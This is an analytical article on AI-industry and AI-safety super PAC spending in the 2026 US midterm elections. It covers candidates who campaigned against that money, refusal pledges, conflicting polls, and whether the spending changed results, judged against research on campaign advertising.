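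AI regulation has already become an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Hickenlooper asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on the first day. He wanted independent evaluations, protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a special Senate committee on AI. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He did not ask for a federal law that overrides state AI laws. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen replied by proposing mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers.

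Smith expects state laws to keep differing after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Before the elections, Leicht argued that the best time to pass an AI law would be just after them, before the next primaries made compromise harder. A deal is possible because Trump wants to override state laws and many Democrats want strong federal rules. The September Senate draft already combined the two.

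Without a deal, existing state laws will stay in force and more states may pass their own. Public First can accept that outcome more easily than Leading the Future can, so the industry may have to offer Democrats stricter federal rules than it would have accepted in 2025.

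## Candidates who ran against AI industry money

By the autumn of 2026, many candidates were telling voters who paid for the AI super PACs' advertisements. When a super PAC with a bland name spends against a candidate, he usually names the billionaires behind it, says they are attacking him because they can't control him, and asks for donations to fight back. A candidate who hasn't been attacked can say much the same if the super PAC is helping her opponent.

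According to Common Dreams, the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that lists the candidates Leading the Future supports and opposes.

### Alex Bores

Bores began using the message the day Leading the Future named him its first target. "There's a few Trump megadonors that made billions of dollars from AI," he said in an interview carried by Good Morning America, adding that they wanted no AI regulation at all. The description of the donors is fair, since Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Donald Trump's super PAC, but the claim about regulation is an exaggeration, because Leading the Future says it wants national rules.

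The network had tried a similar attack on Bores. One of its early ads said he was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", a former cryptocurrency executive. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the claim inaccurate.

It is hard to tell how much money the message raised for Bores. His campaign raised more than Micah Lasher's, but George Conway, whom no AI super PAC attacked, raised far more than either. The groups on Bores's side may have gained more than he did, since Public First Action attributed its late-June surge in donations to a backlash against industry spending.

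Guardrails Alliance criticized AI industry money in its own ads. One ad accused "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" of trying to buy a House seat and ended, "Let's send them a message." According to the journalist Whitney Curry Wimbish, the group planned to show people who already hated AI where the industry's money was going.

### Annie Andrews and "Data Center Darline"

Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won South Carolina's Senate race, campaigned against the money that Leading the Future spent supporting her opponent, Darline Graham. By late September her campaign had a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), which said a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million to "install their puppet". It named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors. It also accused Graham of backing nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers, which it said would raise families'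 electricity and water bills. The page had donation buttons at the top and bottom.

The campaign thus linked a distant super PAC to household bills. It also had a local example, a $2.8 billion computing center in a former Kohler factory in Spartanburg, which residents had gone to court over. In October the data center industry began spending on elections for the first time, starting with support for Graham, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry* (2026).

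The argument is weak where it suggests that the money bought Graham's views. The site quotes her saying "We have to have data centers" and links to a Republican primary debate, so the donors may have supported someone who already agreed with them. The site also doesn't estimate how much the tax breaks would add to anyone's bill.

Andrews's message about money and politics extended beyond the AI industry. She wanted her party to give up corporate contributions and adopt term limits, and she made the cost of living central to her campaign, according to Semafor's *'A path to victory'*. Voters may have chosen her for any of these reasons.

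### Republicans

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill the White House opposed, told Republican primary voters about money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", Axios reported. No AI super PAC is known to have spent against him, so he was running against the industry's influence in general. In Texas, Ben Bius accused "tech billionaires" of trying to buy a House seat. He lost badly to Chris Gober.

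Naming the donors is awkward for a Republican, because some of them also gave to Trump. Attacking data centers is easier, and several Republicans did so:

- Chuck Gray won Wyoming's primary for an open House seat in August after running ads that promised to "stop data centers".
- Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin, ran ads against "data center David Crowley", his Democratic opponent.
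- Stacy Garrity, running for governor of Pennsylvania, accused the Democratic incumbent, Josh Shapiro, of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro then imposed new restrictions on them.

All three examples come from Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). The issue did not always help candidates win. On the night Fiefia won, another Utah legislator, Karianne Lisonbee, lost her primary against Representative Blake Moore after criticizing his position on a huge proposed data center. Moore had not opposed the project but had said local communities should have a say in how it used water.

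### Electricity bills and jobs

Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found political ads about technology companies in 136 races for Congress and governor between July and the end of October. Democrats ran them in 125 of those races and Republicans in 28, so both parties did in 17. The group cited estimates that spending on these ads was about $60 million. For 2020 to 2024, it had found only two ads from Democrats and their allies that mentioned Big Tech.

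Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and its count covers more than the title suggests. Because it searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", many of the ads it counted were unrelated to AI super PACs. A few were clearly related. One criticized Laurie Buckhout, the Republican in North Carolina's 1st District, for having AI super PAC support, and another criticized technology industry donations to Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for Senate in Texas.

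The most common theme was the cost of living. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. Worries about work were just as widespread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters were less angry about anything specific than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". A message about rich donors suits that mood because it lets candidates name the people in control.

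Tomorrow Together, the Democratic super PAC, instead targeted Republicans over their votes in Congress. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported that the group planned to spend $4 million against four House Republicans who had voted for the 2025 budget bill containing the moratorium on state AI laws. All four lost, but the group announced the campaign only five days before the election, when many people had already voted.

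### Pledges to refuse the money

In March 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called on politicians, especially Democrats, to promise not to take AI money, according to Political Bytes (2026). Candidates can refuse direct contributions, but they can't stop super PACs from making independent expenditures to support them.

The pledges handle this problem differently. No Big Tech Money does not address it. Its signers refuse contributions above $200 from the corporate PACs, named executives and lobbyists of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A signer could therefore accept a contribution from an OpenAI executive or benefit from millions of dollars in advertising by Leading the Future. The organizers suggest that candidates use the pledge in a fundraising appeal.

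Candidates who sign the People's Pledge agree to respond to outside advertising by donating campaign money to charity. The donation equals 50% of the advertising's cost if a registered PAC paid for it, or 75% if a "dark-money" super PAC did, according to The American Prospect (2026). Brad Lander signed the pledge in March while challenging Representative Dan Goldman in New York's 10th District, and urged Goldman to do the same.

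AI-focused groups spent about $19.3 million supporting Bores. At the pledge's 50% penalty rate, he would have owed charities nearly $9.7 million, more than twice the $3.7 million his campaign had raised by early June. The pledge can work only if friendly groups believe it and stay out of the race.

Most candidates who wanted to distance themselves from AI industry money did so only by saying so publicly. Paul Kendrick, whom Meta's super PAC supported in his Illinois primary, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he did not want its help. Jack Schlossberg advertised that he took no AI PAC money, although Ron Conway, an OpenAI investor who had given to Think Big, had donated to his campaign. Both examples appear in Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

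Congresswoman Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, had called the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws "outrageous". When Transformer asked about her endorsement by the Leading the Future network, her spokesman said she had not sought it. After the reporter contacted Leading the Future, Hoyle issued a series of friendlier statements and said she refused to "ignore industry". Her spokesman also said she had filled out a questionnaire from the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. She was evidently uncomfortable with the endorsement but did not want to offend a group that had already spent $292,419 on her.

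### What the polls measured

The polls all show that Americans distrust AI and want more regulation. Their results on whether AI affects votes vary widely, mainly because their questions differed.

| Poll | Sponsor or pollster | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue ranking, early 2026 | Blue Rose Research | More than 6,000 people | AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance |
| March | NBC News | Voters nationwide | 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits |
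| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 people | 68% said government had done too little to regulate AI |
| October | Data for Progress, for Guardrails Alliance | More than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | About 75% less likely to back a candidate with AI super PAC support |
| October | Workbench Strategy, for Tomorrow Together | Voters in four swing House districts | Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable |
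| November exit poll | NBC News | People who voted | 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor |
| After the election | Cygnal, a Republican firm | Voters | 1% said AI drove their vote |

Rogelberg cites the March NBC poll and the issue ranking. Blue Rose Research (2026) also found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, so a ranking from early in the year probably understates AI's importance by November.

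The 56% comes from Gage, and the 1% comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Both figures can be right, because a voter may call prices, corruption, the Iran war and data centers all major factors but can give only one main reason for a choice. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, and its 56% may include people who liked them. Cygnal's respondents did want Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies.

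Small differences in wording also affect the results. In its previous survey, early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of people opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them. In May, Gallup found that seven in ten were opposed. Opposition may have grown between the two surveys, but Annenberg also let people answer "neither" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

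### Why "less likely" can mislead

The Data for Progress survey is the most direct evidence that AI money hurts candidates, but it was paid for by Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make that money politically damaging. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes the survey question as asking about a candidate who had "accepted a donation" from an AI super PAC. Super PACs may not donate to candidates. If the pollster used similar words, the question described something that sounds worse than an independent expenditure, because a candidate chooses whether to accept a donation.

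A question like this also gives voters the damaging fact and little else. In a real campaign, voters may never hear that fact, or hear it alongside the candidate's party, record and reply. Many respondents who say "less likely" would not have voted for the candidate anyway.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between a Democrat and a Republican who has AI money, and 75 of them say they would be less likely to support a candidate with such money. If 45 of the 75 already prefer the Democrat, only 30 could switch. If a third of those 30 hear about the money, and one in ten of those who hear changes sides, one voter switches and the Democrat wins 51 to 49. That is enough to decide a very close race, but one voter is far fewer than the 75 who said they would be less likely to support such a candidate.

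In a Tech Oversight poll of Representative Jay Obernolte's California district, 56% of respondents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, but only 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favored weakening them. At least 13% therefore opposed the policy without saying it would count against a candidate.

The Data for Progress survey's comparison of AI with other industries is more useful than the 75% figure. Charles Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance said voters found AI super PACs more toxic than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or the pro-Israel group AIPAC. People who dislike all big donors would presumably object to each of these, so the difference suggests a specific dislike of AI money. A quarter of respondents said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centers. That is very hard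 to believe, because Americans rarely change parties over a single issue.

### When the money comes from the safety side

Campaigning against "AI money" also hurts candidates who want strict AI rules, if people at AI companies help elect them. In North Carolina, Nida Allam attacked Valerie Foushee over Public First's spending. In San Francisco, Saikat Chakrabarti criticized Scott Wiener over support from the same network, although Wiener had written the state's main AI safety law.

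These candidates can reply that their donors want more regulation of the companies they work for. Many do, but this reply takes longer to explain than the accusation, and it doesn't address the objection that rich companies or their staff shouldn't be choosing members of Congress at all. Bores faced the same difficulty over Chris Larsen's support.

Lasher could reject both sides because neither had helped him. Guardrails Alliance avoids some of the difficulty by presenting its donors as workers, parents and unions, though some of those workers have well-paid jobs at OpenAI and other AI companies.

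### Did the message win votes?

Voters acted on their dislike of data centers when they could vote on it directly. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those voters did not have to abandon their party or weigh data centers against other issues, as they do when choosing a senator.

The evidence from candidates' races is weaker. Democrats won the Senate races in all three states that Data for Progress surveyed, but they were winning almost everywhere. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* had them ahead by 53% to 42% nationally among likely voters. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) cites the party's surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd District as a sign that data centers mattered, but a national lead that large could produce surprise wins even if data centers made no difference.

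Newsweek rated members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were "boosters". But boosters were probably not rare among the Republicans who won, since Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on support for data centers. This makes the figure less convincing as evidence that boosters were more likely to lose.

The best test would compare results in similar districts with and without the message. Close statewide races offer little to compare, because Tech Oversight found ads about technology companies in every toss-up race for governor and 86% of the toss-up Senate races. House races offer more, because about a quarter of the Republican-held districts that Democrats had made priority targets had no such ads. Tech Oversight published its count before the vote, so it could not compare the results.

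Campaigning against AI industry money should work best when voters can punish a candidate without changing parties, but even then the results are mixed. Fiefia won, and the Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez lost to a challenger on his left after Guardrails Alliance advertised against him. Allam and Bores both lost narrowly. Allam, who came closer, was attacking money from donors who wanted stricter AI rules.

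## Did the spending change any results?

AI money may have decided one or two close primaries in 2026, most plausibly Valerie Foushee's in North Carolina, but no result in November clearly depended on it. It is hard to be more definite because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the money. The win rates that super PACs like to quote are little help in judging this.

### Why win rates mislead

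After the November election, a spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White counted 84 wins in 92 races and separated the races by how safe they were.

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
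| Total | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The 74 easy wins are almost no evidence that the money changed any results. If Fairshake had backed 74 more favorites and they had all won, its win rate would have risen to 95% even if the money changed nothing. Ten wins in 18 competitive races is about what chance would produce, since 18 coin tosses give ten or more heads 41% of the time. The money could still have helped in those races, because Fairshake's candidates might have won only five of them without it.

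The record looks much worse when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed losing candidates, largely because of Ohio. When Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat there in 2024, the network announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". He won in 2026 despite even heavier crypto spending against him. The shift in the national mood between the two elections explains both results better than the spending does.

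Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries and runoffs, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners. That fits the idea that money matters more in primaries, though the groups may also have been better at picking winners there.

### The AI groups' record

The AI networks' win rates looked just as good. By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Ten of the eleven candidates Public First supported had won. The exception was Alex Bores, who accounts for more than half of the spending that Citation Needed lists for the network.

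Leading the Future also spent heavily on candidates who lost. *Leading the Future*, the page on the network in White's tracker, lists $37.6 million in spending on 50 races. At least four of the network's candidates lost: Darline Graham, Jackson, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout. Their races were 8% of the total, but the network spent at least $7.7 million on them, about a fifth of the money. Graham accounted for $5.2 million of that, more than earlier counts had found.

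The network spent another 22% of its money opposing Bores. By Citation Needed's test, that spending succeeded because he lost, although the winner had co-sponsored his AI law.

White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, sorted crypto and AI industry spending by type of race. Of the 171 contests the two industries entered, 105 were safe bets, which received only 18% of the money. The 44 competitive contests received 72%. The major networks of both industries backed no underdogs.

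Subtracting her figures for crypto gives the AI groups' share, which matches her separate total of $79 million for AI super PACs.

| Where the money went | Both industries | Crypto | AI (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive races and underdogs | $180.6 million | $131.7 million | $48.9 million |
| Favorites in safe or likely seats | $68.9 million | $38.9 million | $30 million |
| Total | $249.5 million | $170.6 million | $78.9 million |

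About 62% of the AI money went to races that either side might have won, but $27.5 million of that went to Bores's primary. Outside that race, AI groups spent more on favorites than on close contests.

White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated it Toss-up or Lean. She counts a primary as competitive if the polls were close. This is a reasonable method, but it has some weaknesses:

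- The tracker uses Cook's ratings from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House. Most of the year's advertising had already run by then, so a candidate who became safe because of early super PAC money would look like someone who never needed it.
- Many House primaries have few public polls, and campaigns pay for some of those.
- Favorites sometimes lose. Four candidates whom crypto groups had backed as favorites won their primaries and then lost in November.

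The classification works better for November, when every race had a rating. White listed twelve competitive general election races with a declared winner by the next morning, and AI groups had spent money on nine of them. The table's totals for those nine include what the groups spent in the same candidates' primaries.

| Groups | Money behind losers | Money behind winners |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-aligned | $6.7 million in six races | None |
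| Safety-aligned | $960,000 in one race | $2.5 million in three races |

Flint's later defeat added at least $590,000 to the industry side's losses. The candidates' parties explain the safety side's apparent easy win at least as well as the money does. The industry-aligned groups backed Republicans in all six of their races, and Democrats won eight of the nine races in the table. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That opposition could have hurt a Republican who received no money from an AI super PAC.

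### The missing comparison

For any candidate, the effect of the spending is

vote share with the spending − vote share without it

in the same election. The official count supplies only the first number. Researchers have to estimate the second from other candidates, places or times, and most of the disagreement about money in politics comes from how they do it.

Spending can also move votes without changing who wins. If every vote a candidate gains comes from the runner-up, a gain of one percentage point widens the margin by two. In that case, the spending changed the result only if it gained the winner more than half of the final margin.

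The answer also depends on whose spending is excluded. Bores might well have won if Think Big had not spent $8.15 million attacking him and his support had stayed the same. That scenario is artificial, though, because Leading the Future's attack helped bring in the $19.3 million in AI money that supported him. With no AI money on either side, he would probably have done worse than he did.

Comparing the candidates who received money with those who did not introduces several biases, which push in different directions.

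| What happened | Example | How it makes the money look |
|---|---|---|
| Groups backed likely winners | Tom Sell, who already had a large lead | More effective than it was |
| Trump endorsed the same candidates | Flint in Montana | More effective in Republican primaries |
| Groups rushed to help candidates in trouble | Graham in South Carolina | Less effective |
| Rivals responded with their own money | Bores in Manhattan | Less effective |
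| The country moved toward Democrats | Most close races in November | Less effective for Republicans, more effective for Democrats |

In the spring, the first two biases were probably the strongest. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Trump had endorsed Flint before Leading the Future pledged money to him, as Fox News reported at the time. In Texas, which offers a rough comparison, all nine non-incumbents whom Trump endorsed for the House won their nominations, with or without AI money.

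The autumn record can instead understate the effect of spending, because a group that spends heavily to rescue a struggling candidate will often lose even if its advertisements work. The same caution applies to a report by Citizens Union (2025), a civic group in New York, on that year's city primaries. Outside groups spent $46 million, and their candidates lost most of the competitive races. Citizens Union presents this as a failure of super PACs, but a count of losses can't show how the candidates would have done without the help.

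A backlash is part of the spending's effect, not a bias in this sense. If Annie Andrews won votes by attacking the money behind Graham, an accurate estimate of the effect would subtract those votes from whatever Graham gained.

### Research on campaign advertising

No study appears to have estimated how many votes the AI super PACs moved in 2026. Research on other campaigns mostly finds small effects, although researchers disagree about their size and how they come about.

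The best-known skeptical result comes from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts, then compare how the two groups vote or say they will vote. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact on candidate choice in a general election was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes worked, but the effect faded. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television.

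In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) studied races from 2000 to 2018 for offices ranging from president to state treasurer. They compared changes in the vote where one side's advertising advantage grew with changes where it did not, and also compared neighboring counties in different television markets. Advertising affected the vote at every level, and much more in races for lower offices than in presidential races. They concluded that it worked mainly by changing people's minds rather than by getting a party's supporters to vote.

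Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used the same kind of county borders to study the 2004 to 2012 presidential elections. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in a party's advertising advantage, which is fairly large, widened its lead in the vote by about half a percentage point. They thought advertising changed which party's supporters voted, which conflicts with Sides and colleagues' conclusion.

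*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) measured the effects of 49 individual advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign by showing them to randomly chosen groups among 34,000 people. Seeing one advertisement raised support for the favored candidate by about 0.7 percentage points on average, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The effect was not much larger for primary advertisements than for general election ones. But most people in the study already knew a lot about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. An advertisement should have more influence on voters who have never heard of the candidates, as is common in a House primary.

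*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (Levitt, 1994) studied spending rather than advertising. It compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so the candidates' lasting strengths and weaknesses canceled out. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

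The evidence is thinnest for House primaries, although AI groups spent most of their money in primaries. Kalla and Broockman's finding and the lack of party labels suggest that spending has larger effects in primaries than in November, but how much larger is mostly guesswork.

### A rough calculation

Apart from its spending on Bores and Graham, Leading the Future spent about $24.2 million on 48 races, an average of roughly $500,000 per race. For comparison, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 to air one ad for Chris Gober across his Texas district.

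The following estimates are illustrations, and the second depends on an assumption:

- **Cautious estimate:** Levitt's $100,000 is worth about $250,000 in 2026. Spending $500,000 would therefore gain a candidate at most about 0.7 percentage points.
- **Generous estimate:** Suppose advertising is about three times as effective in a primary. The same $500,000 would then gain about 2 points.

In a primary with 100,000 voters, typical spending would gain 700 to 2,000 votes, at about $250 to $700 per vote. In a House general election with 300,000 voters, the gain would be about 2,000 votes by the cautious estimate and zero by Kalla and Broockman's average.

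The next table applies both estimates to the amounts that AI groups spent in three primaries. It assumes that doubling the money doubles the votes gained, and that Foushee and Sell took those votes from their opponents. The third column shows how many points the candidate had to gain from the money for it to change the outcome.

| Candidate and outcome | AI money | Gain needed | Cautious estimate | Generous estimate |
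|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee won narrowly | $1.6 million | 0.5 points | 2.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Chris Gober avoided a runoff | $748,000 | 1.25 points | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |
| Tom Sell won his runoff 66% to 34% | $579,000 | 16 points | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |

Foushee's race is the one where the spending most likely changed the result. Both estimates of its effect are probably too high, because voters who have seen an advertisement ten times learn little from the eleventh. But even a quarter of the cautious estimate would have been enough to change the result. Much of the money also arrived in the last days, so its effect had little time to wear off. The main reason for doubt is that Nida Allam campaigned against the spending, and nobody knows how many votes Foushee lost because of that.

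The spending may or may not have helped Gober avoid a runoff, but he was so far ahead that he would probably have won one. Sell needed a much larger gain than the spending could plausibly have produced.

At the same rates, $8.15 million in attacks on Bores would have taken between 11 and 33 points from him, which is hard to believe. Returns must fall steeply at that level of spending. But he needed only two more points to win, so the attacks could have made him lose even if each dollar had very little effect.

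None of this applies directly to Meta's races, where less was at stake and candidates had less money of their own. Mark Pulido's California Assembly primary drew $9.2 million in outside spending and is at least as strong an example as Foushee's. But that money came from several industries, including AI, and the donors also cared about the wealth tax and other business issues.

### How researchers could find out

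The "real experiment" Katie Harbath described to Michigan Public had no control group, but researchers could still estimate the spending's effects in several ways.

Researchers could compare neighboring counties in different television markets (the groups of counties that stations broadcast to), because their voters may be very similar but see different advertisements. If American Mission advertised for Graham much more in one South Carolina market than in the next, researchers could compare the results in counties along the border, allowing for how those counties voted before. This method would work for Senate races and for House districts that span two markets, but not for Bores's primary, because all of Manhattan is in the same market. It would also miss most online advertising and mail.

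In the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomly varied the timing and amount of about $2 million in television and radio advertising (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect soon faded. An AI super PAC could run a similar test by leaving a random tenth of neighborhoods off its mailing list. It would lose little advertising and learn whether its mail worked, but it would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

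**Polls before and after.** Researchers could separate the effect of advertising from national changes by interviewing the same voters before and after a campaign, in a district with the advertisements and a similar one without. Ordinary polls are too imprecise for this, since a poll of 600 people has a margin of error of about four points, twice the shift that would have elected Bores.

Levitt's method could apply when the same two candidates face each other again. Laurie Buckhout lost to Don Davis in 2024 and 2026, but Republicans redrew the district between the two elections, so it would be hard to isolate the money's effect.

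Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment would need nearly 10,000 voters in each of its two groups. For an effect of 0.7 points, it would need about 80,000 in each, more than the 74,947 people who voted in Gober's primary. Researchers will therefore learn more by combining dozens of races than by studying one. That may eventually show the average effect of spending $500,000, but it may not show whether Foushee needed the money to win.

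Pooling is difficult because the AI groups rarely gave very different levels of support to two similar candidates. Researchers would have to match each supported candidate with one from the same party who had the same endorsements and early poll standing but no AI money. There may be few such pairs outside Texas.

### Influence without votes

A super PAC that moved no votes could still gain attention, access to officeholders or a reputation that frightened them. According to White's guide to election night, 26 seats each drew nearly the same amount of crypto spending, about $150,000. A group trying to move votes would have spent more on closer races, so the even amounts look more like gifts to future allies. White describes spending on safe seats as a way to buy or reward loyalty and improve win rates.

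These kinds of influence need different evidence. To measure attention, researchers could count news stories about AI before and after an advertising campaign. To measure access, they could compare which companies' lobbyists new members meet and whose amendments they introduce, but they would also need to know how friendly those members were to the industry before receiving any help. Fear is the hardest to measure, because a frightened legislator may never write a bill.

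A misleading win rate can still affect how legislators behave if they believe it. A member of Congress who hears that a network won 92% of its races may not check how many were safe. Kovacevich thinks the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, it may influence them even if the advertisements didn't work.

An expensive defeat can make a super PAC less intimidating. White argues that lawmakers have much less reason to fear Fairshake now that Brown has returned to the Senate. But Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that crypto committees had spent only about $170 million of roughly $260 million. Some legislators may stay cautious because the remaining money, roughly $90 million, would still pay for many primary advertisements in 2028.
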